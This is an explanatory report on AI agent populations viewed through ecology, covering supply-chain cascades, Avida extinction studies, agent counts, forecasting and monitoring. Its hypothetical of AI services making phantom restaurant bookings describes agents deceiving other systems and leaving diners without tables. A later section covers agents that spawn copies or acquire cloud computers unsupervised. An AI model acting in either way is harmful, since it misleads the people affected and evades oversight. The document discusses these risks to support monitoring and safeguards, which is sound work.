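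Among agents, losses could spread through chains of suppliers. Suppose that each kind supplies data or tools to eight others on average, and that 10% of those fail when they lose the supplier because they can't find a substitute. Each loss then causes 0.8 more on average, each of those causes another 0.8, and the total comes to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 kinds, including the first. If 12% can't find a substitute, the total is 25. At the original 10%, losing an agent that supplies 100 kinds would cause ten kinds to fail directly and about 50 in total.

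A community's stability depends on which agents disappear as well as how many. Strona and Lafferty (2016), in *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile*, evolved 100 communities of hosts and parasites in Avida, then removed host species one at a time and counted the surviving parasite species. The parasites lasted almost as long as under the most favorable order when the hosts most likely to lose out in ordinary competition were removed first, but they disappeared sooner when hosts were removed at random. Specialist parasites had evolved to depend on reliable hosts, so losing a reliable host did the most damage. Data on real fish and their parasites gave a similar result.

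In Strona and Lafferty's experiment, the communities with the most stable histories coped worst with random losses. By the same logic, developers are most likely to build specialized agents on a service that has never failed, which makes its first failure more harmful. A record of surviving small outages is therefore weak evidence that a community could survive the loss of its most dependable member. The comparison is limited because Strona and Lafferty had switched off mutation, so the parasites could not adapt to new hosts, whereas a developer can sometimes connect an agent to another model within a day.

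### Why a shortage can do more damage than a sudden loss

In the thesis *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, Yedid (2007) compared two kinds of disaster in 100 Avida communities of up to 3,600 organisms each. The system supplied resources only for the two simplest logic tasks. Organisms that performed these tasks released by-products that served as resources for harder tasks, forming a food chain with EQU, the hardest task, at the top.

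After 100,000 time steps, Yedid rewound each community and put it through each of two disasters separately. The first killed all but four organisms at random. The second cut the supply of resources to 1% of normal for 5,000 steps and then restored it. The table gives the average time each level of the food chain took to regain its earlier activity.

| Tasks | Steps to recover from random killing | Steps to recover from shortage |
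|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 7,650 | 28,450 |
| AND, OR-NOT, OR | 6,900 | 32,200 |
| AND-NOT, NOR, XOR | 19,950 | 85,150 |
| EQU | 37,050 | more than 100,000 |

A shortage that left the world almost full of organisms did more lasting harm than killing 99.9% of them. During the shortage, performing tasks took processor time and brought almost no benefit, so organisms that did little except copy themselves took over. The average number of instructions needed to reproduce fell from 1,356 to 282. The ability to perform the task EQU had evolved in 87 communities, but only 8 of them still had it when the shortage ended.

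These fast copiers also left little room for anything else, which could have explained the slow recovery. To test this, Yedid put survivors of the shortage into empty worlds. They still recovered more slowly than randomly chosen survivors did, so adapting to the shortage had made recovery harder. Counting species would have hidden much of this damage. The average number of species that could coexist fell from about six to three and then returned to six, although many communities still had nothing at the top of the food chain.

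Losses also continued after the resources came back. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions* (2012), Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues examined the communities' family trees. By the end of the shortage, 48 of the 100 communities had lost an entire branch from the oldest split in their family tree. By the end of the recovery, 80 had, compared with 11 of the undisturbed communities. Milder versions of both disasters had little effect on these old branches.

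Undisturbed communities change too, so comparing a community before and after a disaster can exaggerate the disaster's effects. *Examining Community Stability in the Face of Mass Extinction* (Luo et al., 2019) reports similar experiments in which relatively few undisturbed communities stayed stable throughout. Anyone studying the withdrawal of a popular agent would likewise need a similar market that kept the agent for comparison.

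The experiments suggest that, for deployed agents, a day-long outage may matter less than a year of expensive computing power. After an outage, operators can restart the same agents. When computing power stays expensive, they might replace them with cheaper ones and drop costly extras, such as agents that check other agents' work. Operators can later restore the checking agents from saved copies, but by then the agents they checked may have changed their formats, or the checking may no longer be in anyone's budget.

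### When adaptation steadies a community

Adaptation made matters worse in Yedid's shortage, but it can also keep a community stable. *Digital Ecosystems*, a program that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2026, puts several small neural networks on a shared grid, where they compete for territory. Each network receives input only from a cell and its immediate neighbors. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) describes a design in which every cell holds separate numbers for attack, defense and private information. A network's strength in a cell is the sum of the results of its contests with each of the other networks and with the environment.

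The networks keep learning during the run, and Sakana AI was surprised to find that this stabilized the system. Training pushed back networks that had spread too far and prompted stagnant ones to grow, so users could choose settings close to chaos without the system collapsing. This observation is qualitative, not measured, but it fits May's criterion, because a kind that retreats when it becomes too common has stronger self-regulation. In the invented community, doubling self-regulation from 1 to 2 would raise the limit from 111 kinds to 444. If learning instead made agents rely more on one another and σ rose from 0.3 to 0.45, the limit would fall to 49.

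The steadying effect depends on what the networks learn to do. Sakana AI's training objective discouraged spreading too far, whereas a company has little reason to train its assistant to stop gaining users. Prices that rise or quotas that tighten as a population grows could limit its growth from outside instead.

Agents can also destabilize a system by correcting the same problem at once. Suppose a server has 100 requests too many, and three scheduling agents each move 100 elsewhere. The server is now 200 below its target. If each agent then brings back 200, the server ends up 400 above its target. When k agents each correct a fraction g of an error, the error is multiplied by 1 − kg in every round, so it shrinks only if kg is between 0 and 2. With three agents, the error shrinks if each corrects less than two-thirds of it. With 30, each must correct less than a fifteenth.

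Successful adaptation can also remove the patterns that kept a system steady. *An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) models a market in which trading strategies gain influence when they succeed. The strategies together eliminate predictable price changes, as economists expect in an efficient market. But the market becomes extremely sensitive as it approaches perfect balance, and large price swings follow. The model reproduces the frequency of extreme price changes in real markets, although other models can too.

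How quickly agents adapt also affects stability. An agent that adjusts within minutes to a shortage lasting months will probably cope better than one that doesn't adjust. But if the shortage lasts only an hour, the same agent may have canceled its supplier contracts by the time supplies return. Operators could reduce this risk by letting agents cut their spending immediately but making them wait before taking steps that are hard to reverse.

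## Forecasting and monitoring agent populations

A forecaster needs four types of data to predict whether a community of agents will recover from a shortage, or how close a population is to a threshold. These are a census of the running agents of each kind, the rates at which agents are added and lost, how strongly the kinds affect one another, and measurements of the environment, such as the price of computing power.

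A company that gives each agent its own cloud computer, as OpenAI does with Dots, can easily count its agents. Outsiders have only partial counts. MIT Media Lab's *The invisible economy* points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring agents.

### Partial counts of agents

Public registers can be a poor guide to how many agents are working. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains so that strangers can look them up. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Only about 12,000 of these (7%) had a valid file that declared a service, with rates of 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. Almost half of Ethereum's registrations came from 446 bulk transactions. Some of the 12,000 agents may not be working,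 but researchers can rarely check because agents do their tasks off the blockchain.

Account counts have the same problem. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Security researchers found that only about 17,000 people controlled its registered agents, or 88 agents per person, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

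Internet scans can miss agents as well as overcount them. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 installations of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, were reachable from the internet in late March 2026. OpenClaw's developers meant it to run privately on the user's own device, so a scan finds only the copies someone has exposed, often by mistake. A scan also can't distinguish an active agent from one its owner has forgotten.

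Ecologists have a method for animals they can't count completely. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If two scans find n₁ and n₂ agents, and m agents appear in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁n₂/m.

Analysts can estimate the number of agents from the overlap between two scans. If the scans find 20,000 and 15,000 agents, with 3,000 in common, the estimate is 100,000. The method assumes that every agent is equally likely to be found and that analysts can recognize an agent found in both scans. If a third of those 3,000 agents had changed their addresses between scans, analysts would see only 2,000 matches and estimate 150,000. Neither scan would find agents inside private networks.

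Other sources count products or tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes widely deployed products, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This information helps researchers judge how much agents have in common, but not how many are running. *AgentPulse* (2026) tracks products through 18 public signals, such as benchmark results and mentions on social media.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that the number of public tools for agents grew from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. One agent may use dozens of tools, so this is better evidence about the agents' environment than about the size of their population. Tools that let agents act, for example by running code or controlling a computer, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months. The number of tool servers that can make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200 in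 a year.

### Rates and interactions

A growth rate estimated from past counts can go out of date quickly. ClawHub is a public registry of skills, which are files that tell OpenClaw agents how to do particular tasks. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that it grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days in the spring of 2026. At the same exponential rate, it would have had about 76,600 listings 22 days later. It actually had 68,096, so only a quarter of the predicted growth had happened. A straight-line forecast would also have been too high, at about 72,900. Monthly additions were a better guide, because new listings had peaked in March and fallen to a fraction of that number by May.

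While a population is growing exponentially, an error in its estimated growth rate eventually distorts forecasts more than an error in its estimated size. If a forecaster overestimates the current number of agents by 20%, every later forecast is 20% too high. If the forecaster overestimates the growth rate by 0.1 per month, the forecast after t months is too high by a factor of e^(0.1t). The forecast is 11% too high after one month, 82% too high after six, and 3.3 times the true number after a year. Near the carrying capacity, K, both errors shrink and an error in K matters more.

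Someone who can tolerate a twofold error could therefore use this forecast for about seven months. Ecologists call such a limit the forecast horizon, the subject of *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*. The seven-month estimate assumes that the true growth rate stays constant, but ClawHub's changed.

Interaction strengths are the hardest data to get. Twenty kinds of agent have 380 possible effects on one another, counting each direction separately. Scholl and colleagues could measure such effects among trading strategies because they could rerun their simulated market with different amounts of money in each strategy. A company could do something similar with deployed AI agents by pausing one kind in randomly chosen regions and watching what happened to the others, but there seem to be no public measurements like this.

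### Indicators and early warnings

An analyst who lacks enough data for a full forecast may still be able to use an indicator, a measurement that shows whether risk is rising. Geist and colleagues offer their three ecological indicators as illustrations of this approach, and discuss its limitations and ways to improve AI policy. An indicator's usefulness is limited by the data available to calculate it.

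Some indicators are meant to detect an approaching **tipping point**, where a small further change in conditions causes an abrupt shift to a different state, using only a record of one quantity over time. A lake, for example, can suddenly turn from clear to cloudy as nutrients build up. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the theory. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If a disturbance shrinks at rate λ, it fades over a characteristic time of 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

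Slow recovery also makes each week's numbers more like the previous week's, and it makes ordinary fluctuations larger because new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded. In the simplest model, the correlation between one week and the next is e^(−λ) and the variance is s²/(2λ), where λ is the recovery rate per week and s is the strength of the random disturbances.

| Recovery rate per week (λ) | Recovery time | Correlation between successive weeks | Variance compared with first row |
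|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 week | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 weeks | 0.90 | 10 |

Analysts usually calculate the correlation and variance in a window that moves along the record, then look for a trend. The window needs at least 30 to 50 observations and is often half as long as the record. With weekly counts, a window of 50 observations would then require a record of almost two years, and few kinds of AI agent go that long without a change of model. Hourly counts would shorten the record needed, but the theory also requires conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers.

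The warnings do not always appear. A large random swing may push a system into another state while it is still recovering quickly from small ones. Conditions may also change faster than the system can follow, or a single shock may overwhelm it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that none of these produces the gradual slowing of recovery that the method detects. All three are plausible for AI agents, since a company can double its agents within a month or withdraw a popular model overnight.

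False alarms are common too. If random disturbances become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even though the system is as stable as before. A change in how a platform counts active accounts could also raise the measured variance without any loss of stability. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but never have an abrupt transition.

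Variance and correlation can even fall as a collapse approaches. This happens in one model with an Allee effect, where worsening conditions strengthen the pull back toward the steady number while narrowing the range of population sizes from which recovery is possible. An analyst who watched only for a rise would be falsely reassured.

Measuring recovery directly avoids some of these problems. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend estimating how quickly a system recovers, for instance after a small deliberate disturbance. A company could pause a random 1% of its agents for an hour every month and record how long the agents that depend on them take to return to normal. Steadily lengthening recovery times would be stronger evidence of an approaching tipping point than a rise in variance, though they wouldn't show when it would come.

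### How well ecologists forecast

Early-warning signals should work better in lakes than in most systems, because lakes have long records and well-studied tipping points. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton from nine lakes. They looked separately at plant and animal plankton in each lake and classified only four of these 18 groups as having passed a tipping point. The best type of method, which combined several species, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out guessing. The most common type of method was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. These results overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues had first chosen the data processing that worked best on lakes with transitions.

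One machine-learning model detected 92% of transitions in the monthly data, but it also raised false alarms on 80% of the records without one. If 15 of 100 records led to a transition, about the share in the study, the model would raise 82 alarms, of which 14 would be real. An alarm would therefore raise the estimated chance of a transition only from 15% to 17%.

Ecologists have also struggled to predict invasions. A well-known rule from the 1990s held that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those spread. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer tested the rule on birds, mammals and freshwater fish moved between Europe and North America. They found a success rate of about 50% at each step, so roughly 25% of introduced species spread, rather than the 1% the rule predicts. A rate measured for some kinds of AI agent could be just as wrong for others.

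Forecasts of collapse can fail when the population is miscounted. During the 1980s, Canadian scientists overestimated the stock of cod off Newfoundland, partly because fishing boats still made good catches where the remaining fish gathered. The government closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Agent traffic on a few popular websites could similarly stay high while the number of agents elsewhere fell.

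Forecasts of some broad measures have a better record. *Ecosystem Model Skill Assessment. Yes We Can!* compares how well a marine model reproduced the years 1974 to 2004 with how well it forecast 2004 to 2013, and concludes that its skill was similar. But in the study's own figures, only 39% of the forecast's scores were in or above the middle range of the earlier scores, compared with about 60% expected if skill had not declined. Forecasts of whole-ecosystem measures did better, with 57% beating the earlier scores. Total demand from agents may likewise be easier to forecast than what happens to a single kind of agent.

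Changing conditions don't always make forecasting harder. *Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts* notes that new conditions can make the past a worse guide, but can also reduce randomness and make each observation more like the one before.

Forecasts of human populations are much more reliable, especially over short periods. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* attributes this partly to regular behavior and partly to the information in a population's age structure. Most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive now, and demographers know how old they are. An operator can start 10,000 agents in the morning and shut them all down by evening, so their ages are of little use in forecasting. Hardware is the closest equivalent to age structure. Large data centers take years to build, so forecasters can use planned capacity to estimate the maximum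 number of agents if they know how much computing power each will need.

Early weather forecasts were worse than simple baselines. According to *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices*, they improved partly because meteorologists made many public forecasts and checked them. The study archived its own bird forecasts through 2050 so that others could check them. Forecasters of agent populations have an advantage because they could publish a prediction every week and test it a month later. The baseline would be that next month's number will equal this month's, and a more complicated model is worth using only if it predicts better than that.

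### When developers and agents respond

Developers can read forecasts and change their plans, whereas cod can't respond to stock assessments. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe a more general problem that they call **endogenous non-stationarity**, in which a system's environment changes because others respond to the system's presence. A seasonal rise in travel bookings doesn't count, because it would happen without the system.

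In one hypothetical case, three AI services compete for restaurant tables and learn to make phantom bookings. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the bookings as real demand. On a Friday night, fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get one. An estimate of the number of diners based on past bookings would now be badly wrong, although each service was doing what its developers had trained it to do.

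A developer normally assumes a fixed probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. After deployment, this probability depends on the agent's overall behavior, because people, institutions and other programs adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an agent can undermine itself, because the more it exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to break that pattern. Their proof assumes that these responses hurt the agent enough to outweigh its gains, so how often this happens is still an empirical question.

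This argument is about how developers train and test AI, but it applies equally to a forecaster's growth rates and interaction strengths. A website that blocks shopping agents changes their carrying capacity, K, and agents that find a way around the block change it again. More data from before the block wouldn't help much in estimating the new K.

Statistical associations can also fail to hold without anyone reacting strategically. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features of ClawHub skills, such as downloads and number of files, were associated with whether a skill was still listed in July. None of the associations held when they looked only at skills created before their March cutoff, and the one for downloads reversed. They could not have repeated the whole study later because two of their data sources were withdrawn during it.

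An obvious remedy is to model the responses. Economists have known since the 1950s that a public forecast can account for people's reactions and still come true. Suppose agents would send a ticket site 10 million requests a day if nobody expected them, and the site blocks one request for every two forecast. If the forecast is F million, the site actually receives 10 − F/2 million. A forecast of 10 million leads to only 5 million requests, but a forecast of 6.67 million is correct.

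This works only if the forecaster knows how the site will react. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that anyone can know this for a new and widely used AI system, because its effects at that scale have no precedent. Other parties may also react to the forecaster's model of them, and the possible combinations of reactions soon become too many to manage. Both are strong reasons to distrust a forecast of which kind of agent will dominate in two years.

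These objections are weaker against more modest forecasts. Trivedi and colleagues themselves say that adaptations may be "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, we can expect websites to strengthen their defenses against crawlers without knowing which defense they will choose. Next week's population will equal this week's plus additions minus losses, however anyone reacts, so a company that tracks both can forecast a short way ahead and correct its forecast every few days. A population ceiling set by hardware also holds under most changes in behavior, though a more efficient model can raise it. Conditional forecasts are useful too. An analyst may be unable to predict whether a platform will shut down its bots, but can estimate how many defensive agents a shutdown would remove.

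### Could a system become a lineage?

Rana and Singh, who want measurable thresholds for separating the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, would monitor the conditions for evolution instead of trying to predict its results. Their proposed assessment looks for five properties:

- The system can create new instances on its own.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other traits persist from one version or instance to the next.
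- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, market success, survival or evasion select among the variants.
- Agents can act on their environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

Ordinary commercial assistants already have most of these properties. They save memories, developers release new versions of them, customers choose among them, and they can use a browser. The first property is therefore the most informative, because it distinguishes agents that start other agents from those that people start. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during a continuous run. This gives the system variation and persistence even if it never starts a copy of itself elsewhere.

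Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep **lineage records** of each version's prompts, memory, tools, merged models, reward models and settings. Under their conditions for release, agents must not acquire cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and variants must be signed and developers able to revoke them. They also call for sandboxes, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

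Most of these are yes-or-no rules, although the letter asks for measurable thresholds. Regulators could set a numerical threshold if lineage records also noted what started each agent. In Crawley and Tanaka's model of independent agents, an agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average and adds κq agents per round, so it adds κq/μ agents over its lifetime. With κ = 0.5, q = 0.15 and μ = 0.1, this is 0.75. Each agent that a person starts then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including itself, before the line dies out. If the number were above 1, the line would be expected to grow even if people started no more agents. A regulator could require action well below 1, since the number may rise as agents collaborate.

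Lineage records have practical drawbacks besides the difficulty of tracing traits that come from several sources. The saved memories in them may contain users' private information, and the people most likely to release a dangerous agent are the least likely to keep such records.

### Monitoring populations and testing models

Developers can run tests of single models before release, repeat them under the same conditions and trace a failure to a particular change. But these tests only cover situations that somebody thought to include. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly reported failures, compares its records with InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read. All 1,054 of the benchmark's cases fall into three of the registry's twelve types of deployment. Tests of one agent also miss crowding, imitation and population thresholds, because these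 require other agents.

Monitoring can detect such effects in actual use, but often only after they have done some harm. Causes are also hard to identify from monitoring data. If traffic jumps after a new model comes out, the cause may be the model or a holiday that started the same week. Monitoring can also miss rare failures and agents that nobody counts.

Calculating an incident rate from reports requires a count of deployed agents. If reported failures double while the number of agents quadruples, the reported rate per agent has halved. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its records can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because it has no count of deployed agents and some organizations disclose far more than others.

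Automatic monitors also make mistakes. ClawHub displays results from three security scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills and agree on which ones raised a real concern. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those. A rise in flagged skills could therefore come from a change in a scanner.

Some methods combine testing and monitoring. Trivedi and colleagues call for dynamic evaluation, in which the people or programs that interact with a system adapt to it during the test. Ecological red teaming also varies the number of agents. Both can reveal problems before release, but only if the simulated participants react roughly as real ones would. Developers can check this by recording predictions for each stage of a gradual release, then comparing them with what happens.

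A measurement also has to lead to action in time. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) recommends early intervention and risk thresholds that trigger a prompt response. Agreeing on the response beforehand matters most when a population is growing fast, because one that doubles every month grows eightfold during a three-month review.
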